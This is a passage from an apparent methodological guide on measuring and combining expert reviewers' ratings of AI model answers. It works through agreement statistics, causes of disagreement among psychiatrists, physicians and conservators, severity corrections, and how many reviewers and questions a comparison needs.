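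People share biases too, as a panel of only vascular surgeons or only SPAB members might. James notes that tight deadlines can also raise agreement by pushing reviewers towards the same superficial judgement.

A narrow rubric can produce agreement even on a mixed panel. Suppose the charity defined accuracy as "5 if the answer follows SPAB's guidance, 1 if it doesn't". Restorers and conservative repairers could both apply that rule, and alpha might be close to 1. The scores would measure conformity with SPAB's guidance, so a restorer could give a score of 1 to advice they thought was excellent.

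Agreement still matters because a rating that is mostly noise can't track any quality well. In standard measurement theory, a score's correlation with the underlying quality can't exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For one of Kishore's human raters, with a reliability of 0.69, the maximum is 0.83. But the theory counts all disagreement as error, so this limit is too low for a panel whose members apply different but coherent standards, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did.

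High agreement is better evidence of validity when other explanations for it are less plausible. If restorers and conservative repairers who trained in different places independently say that following an answer would destroy the stone, shared bias is a less likely explanation than if six former colleagues had said so. *Unjamming Deferrals* calls its reviewers' consensus a "stable reference", which is a suitably modest claim. A stable reference gives similar results each time, but showing that it is correct requires separate evidence, such as planted errors or results from real repairs.

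### What to report

The charity should report agreement separately for each criterion. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, all three reviewers gave the same score for groundedness on 89.7% of items, but for correctness on only 55.8%. A single combined figure would have overstated how much they agreed on correctness.

For each criterion, the organiser should report at least one plain percentage of agreement and one measure that corrects for chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both because skewed labels can lower kappa and alpha even when judges usually agree. For five-point scores, *M-GATE* adds the share of score pairs that differ by no more than one point, which separates small differences from large ones. The organiser should also state the version of each statistic, including the weights for kappa, the difference function for alpha,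 and whether an ICC describes a single reviewer's scores or the reviewers' average.

Every agreement figure needs a confidence interval. The kappa of 0.29 for the mostly acceptable answers has a wide 95% interval, roughly −0.07 to 0.65, because it depends heavily on the ten answers that at least one reviewer failed. For the even mixture, the interval is about 0.73 to 0.95. The bootstrap, used by Cohn and colleagues and in *M-GATE*, is a common way to calculate these intervals. A computer draws a new set of items from the original ones many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the statistic each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

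Such intervals can still be too narrow. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, observes that the usual methods account for the choice of items but not of raters. The charity's interval would describe how agreement might vary if the same six conservators rated different answers, but six other conservators could agree much more or much less.

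The main agreement figures should come from the ratings reviewers gave before any discussion or adjudication (settling disagreements by talking them through or bringing in another reviewer). Cohn and colleagues ended with one agreed label for every extract, but they also published the agreement figures from before the discussion.

An entry in the charity's report might then read as follows, with invented figures:

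> Six reviewers scored 80 answers for accuracy before discussing them. Pairs of reviewers gave identical scores 43% of the time and scores within one point of each other 79% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha for ordered scores was 0.41 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.51, allowing only for the choice of answers). Reviewers chose "Cannot assess" for 22 of the 480 ratings. Their average scores ranged from 2.9 to 3.8.

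The range of the reviewers' average ratings shows how much they differ in severity. The charity should also publish the individual ratings without names, so that readers can calculate other statistics and see which answers divided the panel.

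## Why practitioners disagree and how to combine their ratings

An alpha of 0.41 shows that the conservators often differ about accuracy. The charity also has to find out why, because each cause has a different remedy. Suppose one conservator gives an answer a 2 and another gives it a 5. One of them may have skimmed the answer or may be a harsh marker. They may understand "accuracy" differently or have pictured different walls. Or they may both have read carefully, understood the rubric alike and pictured the same wall, but hold different views of good conservation.

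### Five causes of disagreement

| Cause | Sign to look for | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | The reviewer scores the same answer differently on another day, or withdraws the score when asked about it | Shorter sessions and a chance to correct slips |
| Severity | The reviewer scores below colleagues on nearly every answer but ranks the answers as they do | Clearer anchors or a statistical correction |
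| Different readings of the rubric | The gap appears on one criterion, and the reviewers explain its wording differently | Rewording the criterion and rating again |
| Missing context | The reviewers describe different buildings when asked what they assumed | Adding the facts and rating again |
| Principled disagreement | The gap follows the reviewers' schools and survives all the remedies above | Nothing, unless somebody changes their mind |

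The charity's eight repeated answers will show how much a conservator's scores for the same answer vary. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked experts to rescore business proposals after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, but there may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth. Some experts may also have changed their minds rather than corrected a slip. But if conservators' scores vary as much, that variation is enough to explain a one-point gap between two conservators.

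Reviewers' written reasons help identify accidental errors. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled how pairs of sentences relate and explained each label. In a second round, they judged their own explanations and their colleagues'. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it. The charity could ask its conservators to review the reasons in the same way some weeks after rating, so that they could withdraw mistakes without deferring to a colleague. The method can't catch a mistake if the conservator who made it still accepts their original reason.

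It can be hard to tell whether practitioners disagree because they read the rubric differently or because they hold different professional views. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 cases for *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI advice on cancer treatment. One matched the benchmark's labels on all 50 cases and the other on 34. The second oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice where the written definitions required something else, or may have judged the cases differently. Asking that oncologist to relabel the 16 mismatched cases strictly by the definitions would help show which explanation is right. Organisers can also prevent some misreadings by checking the written guidelines for common types of gap before the calibration session. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of language models, recommends this so that experts don't spend their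 time finding the gaps themselves.

To detect missing context, the charity can ask on the form, "What did you assume about the building?" If one conservator writes "solid stone" and another writes "cavity wall", the charity knows to add the wall type to the question.

The charity can identify principled disagreement partly by ruling out the other causes and partly by predicting where it will occur. It records each conservator's school before rating starts, so it can write down which answers restorers and conservative repairers should rate differently. If the two groups disagree about recarving but not about gutters, their schools are a better explanation than carelessness, because careless ratings wouldn't vary by school in that way.

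Some answers are harder to rate than others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how people and language models classify texts. Experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models labelled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that the models labelled differently. An organiser could use disagreement between models to find answers that are likely to need extra reviewing time, though it wouldn't show why those answers are hard to rate.

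### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems, varying how serious the problem was and how directly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each wrote 90 replies. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on other examples. Each then independently rated all 360 replies on eight criteria, without knowing which model had written them. Scores on every criterion ran from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), so a 5 for harm meant the reply was safe.

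The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for one reviewer and for the average of all three, followed by each psychiatrist's average score.

| Criterion | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Seriousness of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
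| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

With all criteria pooled, the single-reviewer ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between replies. The replies may have been fairly similar in quality, which would lower the ICC, but the psychiatrists' average scores also differed widely. On boundaries, psychiatrist C averaged 1.69 points below psychiatrist A.

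The psychiatrists disagreed considerably about every topic. They disagreed most about the most dangerous topics, where replies risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts. Scores for these replies lay an average of 0.60 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.46 points for replies about ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement. The difference between the suicide and ADHD replies is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.26 points), but it is small on a five-point scale.

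In interviews after the rating, the three described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that avoided harm. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat. C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a model can't know these, C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few replies did, and C gave 332 of the 360 a score of 2. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

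Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is irreducible. In their view, any agreement gained through more calibration would reflect conformity, and adjudication would require a psychiatrist to abandon a legitimate clinical philosophy for a correct answer that doesn't exist.

### Is that disagreement irreducible?

Boundaries, the criterion with the lowest agreement, is also poorly written. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role and, where warranted, a recommendation to see a professional. A reply that refers the user to a doctor, avoids diagnosis and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Rater A could reasonably focus on the referral and rater C on the missing statement.

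Two yes/no questions would probably remove much of this disagreement: "Does the reply make clear that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional help where needed?" The psychiatrists could then agree on what the reply contains but still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters. That disagreement may well be principled, but it is narrower than the one the researchers measured.

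Their account of psychiatrist C also conflicts with the rubric, on which higher harm scores mean safer replies. C's scores rated the replies the safest of the three psychiatrists' scores, but the paper interprets them as a sign that C thought the replies more dangerous, in line with C's strictness about boundaries and empathy. C may have found the replies safe but inadequate, which is coherent but differs from the view the paper describes. C may instead have read the harm scale upside down, which another session could correct, but this seems less likely because the full scale was on the screen beside each reply.

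The paper also takes the negative alpha for boundaries (−0.203) to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a consistent difference in severity between raters can produce a negative alpha by itself, as with the invented harsh conservator who scored every answer 2. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A scored 4, but also to 92% of all replies.

Missing context probably also contributed to the disagreement. B said that reviewers had to imagine who was receiving each reply, and that another reviewer "might imagine a different person". The charity has the same problem with its damp wall. Giving the psychiatrists the user's age, history and access to care might have brought some of their scores closer together.

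No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, and the three also differed in specialty and clinical experience (four years for A, thirteen for B and eight for C). The study therefore can't separate the effect of an outlook from the effects of other differences between the psychiatrists.

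The interviews are valuable evidence that the psychiatrists had reasons for their scores, but people may also construct reasons afterwards. Lin and colleagues adjusted a small language model to imitate nine experts' scores. When they gave it each expert's stated criteria as well as their background, the imitation became less accurate for seven of the nine. They suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't put into words, or that the criteria, collected after the scoring, were partly rationalisations. A larger model might have made better use of the criteria, so this is only modest evidence.

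The psychiatrist study shows that careful specialists can still disagree substantially after ordinary calibration, and it gives good reason to think that some of their disagreement about boundaries was principled. It doesn't establish how much disagreement would remain with a better rubric, fuller cases and repeat ratings. Jafari and colleagues call for replication with other panels and accept that refined calibration might resolve some differences. A stronger test would recruit several psychiatrists for each outlook, have them declare that outlook in advance, and have them rate some replies again.

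### The physicians behind HealthBench

HealthBench is OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. To check its automated scoring, physicians judged whether models' answers met particular criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements, made by 186 physicians using 34 criteria. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one answer and one criterion. Most cases (94.1%) had judgements from exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

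The researchers found that differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the yes/no labels, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was unexplained. Few physicians were much harsher or more lenient than the rest overall, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians changed the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

The unexplained 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement, because the statistical model had no term for the case. Suppose two physicians judged 100 answers on one criterion, and both passed the same 50 and failed the rest. They would agree perfectly, yet this model would leave all the variation unexplained.

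The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the variation is disagreement about the same case. With yes/no labels, the variance within cases is half the proportion of pairs that disagree. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so the variance within cases was about 0.11, or about 60% of the total variance of 0.18. Nearly all of that 60% falls within the 81.8%, and most of the other 20 or so percentage points in the 81.8% are probably real differences between answers.

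Borgohain and Mariathas looked for features that predict when physicians will disagree. The medical specialty of the question, the wording of the criterion and the text of the case had little or no predictive value. Physicians disagreed most about borderline answers, but this is partly true by definition, since a case on which everyone agrees can't have a middling pass rate.

The most useful result concerns missing context. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

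| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording raised the odds that raters disagreed to 2.55 times the odds for questions with no uncertainty (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

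One possible reason is that two physicians who might choose different treatments can still agree that medicine has no settled answer, and agree on whether a reply admits it. Similarly, two conservators who can't predict how long a mortar will last may agree that an answer is too confident about it. So the result doesn't mean contested questions are easy to rate on every criterion.

The researchers compared existing groups of questions and didn't add or remove facts themselves, so the groups may also have differed in topic or in the criteria applied. The categories explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Adding missing facts to its questions would take the charity little effort and would likely reduce disagreement, but it probably wouldn't remove most of it.

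### Why the studies point in different directions

Individual reviewers seem to matter a lot in the first study and hardly at all in the second. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers collected and analysed the ratings.

The psychiatrists scored broad qualities on five-point scales, which leave a lot of room for personal standards. A psychiatrist who finds a reply slightly cold can give it a 3 when a colleague gives it a 4, but a physician with the same reservation may still tick "met" for a specific criterion. The number of reviewers also matters, because psychiatrist C supplied a third of the psychiatrists' ratings, while one unusual physician among 186 has little influence on the total.

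The 2.4% also captures only overall leniency. C was strict about boundaries and generous about harm, which would partly cancel out in an overall average. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, the new term accounted for about half of the variation they had attributed to the criteria, or roughly 8% of the total. Differences between individual physicians may therefore be several times as large as the 2.4% suggests.

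Most HealthBench cases belonged to general fields such as family medicine, internal medicine and emergency medicine, where physicians may share more standards than psychiatrists do about how an AI should talk to someone in distress. With two physicians per case and no record of their outlooks, the analysis couldn't have found coherent schools of thought even if they existed. No physician judged a case twice, so the analysis, like the psychiatrist study, couldn't measure how consistent each rater's own judgments were.

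The charity's panel is more like the psychiatrists. It has few reviewers, broad five-point criteria and two known schools, so the charity should expect individual reviewers to affect the results. HealthBench suggests limiting this effect with more specific criteria and more complete questions.

### What a mean can hide

Suppose a panel of three restorers and three conservative repairers gives these accuracy scores to three answers. A score of 4 or 5 counts as acceptance.

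| Answer | Restorers | Conservative repairers | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recarve the worn figure | 5, 5, 4 | 1, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | Tied, 3 to 3 |
| Clean the soot with a mild method | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | Rejected, 6 to 0 |
| Use a particular lime mortar | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 3.5 | 4 | Accepted, 5 to 1 |

The first two answers both have a mean and median of 3. Every panelist rated the soot answer 3, while the recarving answer's ratings were all higher or lower. A reader who saw only the mean would think the panel found the recarving advice mediocre.

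When each score has a written anchor, the mean can match a description that no rater chose. If psychiatrist A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, the mean is 3, which in that rubric describes a reply that has a partial disclaimer and is slightly too directive.

The mean also depends on who is on the panel. If each member gave the recarving answer their school's average score, a panel of four restorers and two conservative repairers would give it a mean of 3.6, while a panel of two restorers and four conservative repairers would give it 2.4. Jafari and colleagues are right to call averaging a policy choice, because it determines how much each outlook counts.

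Averaging can still be useful despite their objection. The average household size describes no actual household, but a water company can use it to plan supply. If the charity has to choose one model, it needs some way to combine six opinions across 40 questions. Averaging also reduces the effect of lapses and individual quirks. The psychiatrists' pooled ICC rose from 0.269 for one reviewer to 0.525 for the average of three. Part of that gain comes from averaging out differences in outlook, so the panel's mean is more stable but still doesn't represent any one practitioner's standard.

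Averaging is safest when one school scores higher than the other but both prefer the same model. Suppose restorers give Model A an average of 3.9 and Model B 3.4, while conservative repairers give them 3.3 and 2.9. Both schools prefer Model A, so the overall difference is a fair summary. If the conservative repairers had given Model B 3.6, the winner would depend on how many members of each school the charity had recruited, and the charity should report that.

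### Median and majority

The median limits the influence of one extreme score. That helps if the conservator who gave the mortar a 1 misread the question, but it hurts if that conservator is the only reviewer who knows that the mortar fails on exposed towers. A majority vote has the same weakness and also ignores how good each reviewer thinks an answer is, so an answer that five conservators barely accept looks the same as one that all five admire.

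With either method, the charity should read a lone dissenter's reason before it settles on a summary.

### Adjudication and Delphi rounds

Adjudication works well when two conservators disagree about a fact that a third person can check, such as the date of a document or whether an answer mentions planning consent. It works badly when they disagree about recarving, because the adjudicator belongs to a school of thought too.

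*Evaluating Clinical Competencies of Large Language Models with a General Practice Benchmark* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a typical procedure. Two general practitioners scored each response independently, and if they differed by more than ten points on any item, a more senior colleague decided or the three reached a consensus. The threshold saves time, but two doctors could differ by nine points on many items without any review. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* combined several physicians' judgements, which settled most labels with less reliance on any one person and kept a record of the disagreement.

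One reason to measure agreement before adjudication is that adjudication itself can raise it. In *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025), three student researchers rated summaries of product reviews. When their scores differed by two points or more, the raters discussed them until the gap was one point or less. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86, but some increase was inevitable because the rule removed every gap of two points or more.

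In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and usually see an anonymous summary of the group's answers in between. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague.

Li and colleagues used Delphi rounds to design the evaluation, not to score the answers. Ten experts in general practice and two in medical informatics needed three rounds to agree on 6 main competencies, 14 narrower ones and a weight for each. This is a good use of the method, because panelists need a shared rubric but don't have to agree about every answer. The charity could use Delphi rounds to decide which kinds of damage should fail an answer outright.

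### Correcting for severity

A severity correction estimates the score each answer would have received from a reviewer of average strictness. The simplest version adds half a point to every score from a conservator who averages half a point below the panel. This is fair only if the conservator rated answers about as good as those the other panelists rated, because a conservator who happened to receive the worst answers would also have a low average.

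Many-facet Rasch models address this by estimating the quality of the answers and the severity of the reviewers together. For each pair of neighbouring scores, such as 3 and 4, the model uses this formula:

> log of the odds of the higher score = Q − D − S − T

Q is the quality of the answer, D the difficulty of doing well on the criterion, S the severity of the reviewer and T the difficulty of that step on the scale. Suppose Q is 1.5, D is 0.2 and T is 0.3. For a reviewer of average severity (S = 0), Q − D − S − T is 1.0, so if the score is either a 3 or a 4, the chance of a 4 is 73%. For a harsh reviewer with S = 1.2, the result is −0.2 and the chance falls to 45%. Fitting the model to all the scores gives the values that match them best. The model can also include separate values of T for each reviewer, which reveal who avoids the ends of the scale.

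The statistical model can separate a harsh reviewer from a poor answer only if the reviewers' assignments overlap. If one conservator rated all of Model A's answers and another rated all of Model B's, a lower average could be due to either the model or the conservator, and no statistical method could separate the two. When everybody rates everything, as on the charity's panel, a uniformly harsh reviewer lowers both models' averages by about the same amount, so correcting for harshness would change individual reviewers' scores but hardly affect the comparison between models.

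Correcting for rater effects can matter more when raters are assigned unevenly. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) reanalysed scores that 15 trained raters had given to news summaries from 19 sources, including language models and human writers. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had received many of its scores from a harsh rater who favoured the middle of the scale.

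Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. They fitted the correction separately for each source, and a version that included the source as a term didn't work, so the corrected scores for different sources may not share a common scale. The new ranking shows that a correction can change which source ranks first, but it isn't firm evidence that the new order is right.

Common Rasch models also make strong assumptions. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), they typically treat a rater's severity as the same for every subject and constant through a session, and many treat all raters as equally consistent. A conservator who gets tired or is harsh only about recarving would break these assumptions.

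Adding a constant to all of a rater's scores to correct for severity can leave large disagreements in place and make others worse. Psychiatrist C averaged 0.22 points below the panel across all eight criteria. Adding 0.22 to each of C's scores would raise C's average for boundaries only from 2.13 to 2.35, still far below the other raters' averages, and would raise C's average for likelihood of harm from 4.78 to 5.00, even further above theirs.

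A more flexible statistical model adds a term for each combination of reviewer and criterion. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, did this for nine language models that answered ten questions about possible hate speech. In 30 of the 90 combinations, the language model was significantly stricter or more lenient than expected from its general severity. This term is useful for finding a criterion that one reviewer reads differently. But if the charity used it to correct the conservative repairers' scores on recarving, it would treat a professional standard as an error. The charity should correct for severity only where the gap is similar across criteria and types of question, and publish the uncorrected results beside the corrected ones.

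### Separate results for each school

When practitioners disagree on principle, the most informative summary is one result per school. Restorers give the recarving answer a mean rating of 4.7 and conservative repairers give it 1.3, so an owner who already favours one approach can use that school's figure.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their outlook before they start rating. This is better than grouping them afterwards by their scores, which would produce two groups that appear to disagree even if the differences were random. If there are no declared schools, a statistical model can search for groups. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes one that groups annotators by how they label possibly racist texts and gives each text a separate score for each group. Three conservators per school are too few for such a search, and even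 the declared groups' averages could change noticeably if one member were replaced.

Separate results also take longer to read and can exaggerate a division. The schools may not differ at all on questions about gutters or soot, and two columns of nearly identical figures would wrongly suggest that they do. The charity should first check how far the schools agree on each criterion and type of question, then combine the scores where they broadly agree and separate them where they don't.

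### What to publish

Readers who disagree with how the charity summarized the ratings should be able to summarize them differently. This requires a file with one row per rating, containing the answer, the criterion, the score or "cannot assess", the reviewer's code, the reviewer's written reason and the answer's position in the session. If a score changed after discussion, the file should include both the original and the revised score.

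Each reviewer needs the same code throughout the file, because otherwise nobody can estimate a reviewer's severity or notice that one person gave most of the low scores. Borgohain and Mariathas could measure the effect of individual physicians only because HealthBench had anonymous identifiers. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had judged. They found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but they acknowledge that these guesses were too rough to rule it out. A column for specialty would have allowed a proper test.

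The charity should therefore publish each conservator's school and specialty along with the code. In a small profession, adding the region and exact years of experience could identify someone, so broad bands are better. A written reason that mentions a particular church can also identify its author. The charity should tell the conservators before they begin what it will publish, and give them a chance to remove identifying details.

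Splits that remain after the checks need their own list, with no combined score. An invented entry might read:

Three restorers scored Model B's answer about a worn medieval figure 5, 5 and 4 for accuracy, while three conservative repairers scored it 1, 1 and 2. All six knew the type of stone and the owner's wishes, and all six stood by their scores three weeks later. The restorers said that the surviving detail was already illegible and that a recognisable figure would serve the building's use as a church. The conservative repairers said that recarving would remove the last of the medieval surface and replace it with guesswork. The disagreement remains unresolved.

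## How many reviewers and how many questions

The charity chose six conservators and 40 questions without calculating what claims those numbers could support. The numbers it needs depend on what it wants to claim. To give a single answer a reliable score, it needs enough reviewers for their individual differences to average out. To establish which of two models is better, it also needs enough questions. To describe how opinion varies across the profession, it needs far more reviewers than most organisers can recruit, though a few questions may be enough.

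### Scoring one answer

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of a panel's average score from the reliability of one reviewer:

> reliability of the average = K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r)

The average of K reviewers' scores has a reliability of K × r ÷ (1 + (K − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one reviewer. For the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, r was 0.269 across all criteria, so their average had a reliability of 3 × 0.269 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525. Six similar psychiatrists would reach 0.69, about eleven would reach 0.80, and 25 would reach 0.90.

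The number of reviewers needed also varies greatly between criteria. For a reliability of 0.80, the charity would need ten such psychiatrists to rate active listening (r = 0.295) and 42 to rate boundaries (r = 0.087). *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range among crowd workers who rated 200 conversations about films. One worker's reliability was 0.30 for the accuracy of the recommendations and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging about five workers raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.41. If a criterion needs 30 or 40 reviewers, the organiser should try rewriting it before recruiting them.

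Some panels need far fewer reviewers. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians judged how safely chatbots handled 90 conversations with simulated users, and their inter-rater reliability was 0.77. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the psychiatrists' 0.269, because the clinicians chose between categories while the psychiatrists gave five-point scores. If the figures were comparable, two reviewers would be enough to pass 0.80. But the clinicians disagreed 229 times, and their most common disagreement (27.5%) was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", so even a fairly reliable panel can split over whether a reply is excellent or dangerous.

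A reliable average can still combine scores based on incompatible standards, as it would for the recarving answer. The Spearman-Brown formula treats the gap between restorers and conservative repairers as noise, so a larger random panel only makes the average across schools more precise. If the charity reports each school separately, it should apply the formula within each school.

### Comparing two models

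The charity can compare Models A and B without a very reliable score for each answer, because errors on individual answers partly cancel out over 40 questions. It needs the standard error of the average difference between the models, which is roughly how much that average would vary if it repeated the study with different questions and conservators.

For each question, the organiser subtracts a conservator's score for Model B's answer from the same conservator's score for Model A's. This removes general severity. The paired differences still vary for three reasons:

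- question variance: Model A's lead is larger on some questions than on others;
- reviewer variance: some conservators favour Model A more than others do, whatever the question;
- residual variance: everything else, such as one conservator's unusual reaction to one answer.

With N questions and K reviewers who each rate everything, the variance of the average difference is:

> question variance ÷ N + reviewer variance ÷ K + residual variance ÷ (N × K)

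The standard error is the square root of the total. Suppose the three variances are 0.30, 0.10 and 0.90.

| Design | From questions | From reviewers | Residual | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 questions, 6 reviewers | 0.0075 | 0.0167 | 0.0038 | 0.167 |
| 80 questions, 6 reviewers | 0.0038 | 0.0167 | 0.0019 | 0.149 |
| 40 questions, 12 reviewers | 0.0075 | 0.0083 | 0.0019 | 0.133 |

Doubling either the questions or the reviewers doubles the number of ratings, but extra reviewers help more here because they reduce the largest of the three parts. With only six reviewers, the standard error can't fall below 0.129 however many questions the charity writes. If the reviewer variance were 0.01, extra questions would help more, because 80 questions would give a standard error of 0.085, compared with 0.101 for twelve reviewers.

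A common mistake is to treat the 240 paired differences as 240 independent observations. Their total variance is 1.30, so this gives a standard error of √(1.30 ÷ 240) = 0.074, less than half the correct figure. Suppose Model A leads by 0.25 points. With the wrong standard error, the 95% interval is 0.11 to 0.39, which looks like a clear win. The correct interval is about −0.13 to 0.63, so the models may be equally good. It extends more than the usual two standard errors on each side because six reviewers are too few to estimate precisely how much reviewers vary.

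The charity could instead limit its claim to these six conservators. It can then leave out the reviewer term, because it isn't generalising to other reviewers. The standard error falls to 0.106 and the interval becomes roughly 0.04 to 0.46. The ratings therefore show that this panel's average favours Model A, but not that conservators in general would favour it.

Radiologists have for years distinguished claims about the readers in a study from claims about readers in general. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, show how to plan a comparison of two kinds of heart-and-chest MRI. Their pilot data came from five radiologists who each looked for a tear in the aorta in scans of 114 patients. For a claim about radiologists in general, a new study would need 170 patients with six radiologists, or 213 with five, to have an 80% chance of detecting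 a difference of 0.05 on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. For a claim about only the five radiologists taking part, 126 patients would be enough.

Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four reviewers, and preferably more, for any claim about reviewers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the claim to the people in the study. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, which cites this advice, recruited four consultants, four senior residents and nine residents, with more residents because they were expected to differ most from one another. By the same standard, the charity's three restorers and three conservative repairers are too few to represent either school. The exact numbers don't carry over to repair advice, because the radiologists' scans had a known diagnosis to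 score against, but having few reviewers still limits how far the results generalize.

### Crossed and overlapping designs

In a crossed design, every reviewer rates every answer. This design is simple to analyse, lets the organiser compare any two reviewers on all the answers, and uses ratings efficiently. Hillis and Schartz calculate that, in a comparison of two kinds of scan, eight radiologists who each read both kinds for 134 patients would provide about as much statistical power as 20 radiologists who each read only one kind for 135 patients. The crossed design would need 2,144 readings instead of 2,700.

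A crossed design becomes impractical when there are too many answers for one person to read. In a partly overlapping design, each reviewer takes only some of the questions and shares them with a changing group of colleagues. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues used this design for English-to-German translations in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024). Seven professional translators, A to G, rated seven sets of documents. A, B and C rated the first set, B, C and D the second, and so on around the circle. The shared members provide the overlap needed to correct for differences in how severely reviewers rate.

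Whoever rates Model A's answer to a question should also rate Model B's. In simulations using real ratings, Riley and colleagues found that having the same translator rate all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled the stability of the English-to-German ranking, compared with assigning translations without that rule.

The variance formula still works if every reviewer rates the same number of questions and every question has the same number of reviewers, but the organiser has to divide the residual variance by the actual number of paired differences. Suppose the charity recruits twelve conservators and gives each of them 20 of the 40 questions, so that six people still rate each question. It collects 240 paired differences, as before, but the standard error falls from 0.167 to 0.140. Each conservator also reads 40 answers instead of 80, though the charity has to recruit and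 brief six more people.

### More questions or more ratings per question

Studies of how to divide a fixed number of ratings seem to contradict one another. The main reason is that they measure different things.

Riley and colleagues wanted to rank 13 to 15 translation systems by average quality. They simulated many evaluations from their data and checked how often a second evaluation reproduced every significant difference found in the first. Rating a given number of documents once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. This follows from the variance formula, because two ratings of the same document share whatever is unusual about that document. For the charity, the standard error would be 0.147 if six conservators each rated a different 40 of 240 questions, and 0.167 if all six rated the same 40. But with one reviewer per question, the charity couldn't measure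 agreement, and nobody would catch a dangerous answer that the reviewer missed.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations comparing how well two models reproduce people's ratings of posts and comments. In these simulations, five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, detecting the difference in the models' average error took at least 25 ratings per item. When the comparison counted only how often each model came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item.

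In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) found that, on the most favourable measure for each of five datasets, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough, usually with more than ten per item. More ratings per item generally helped on measures that compared the full spread of human labels. When they scored models only on matching the most popular label, one rating per item, or very few, usually worked best.

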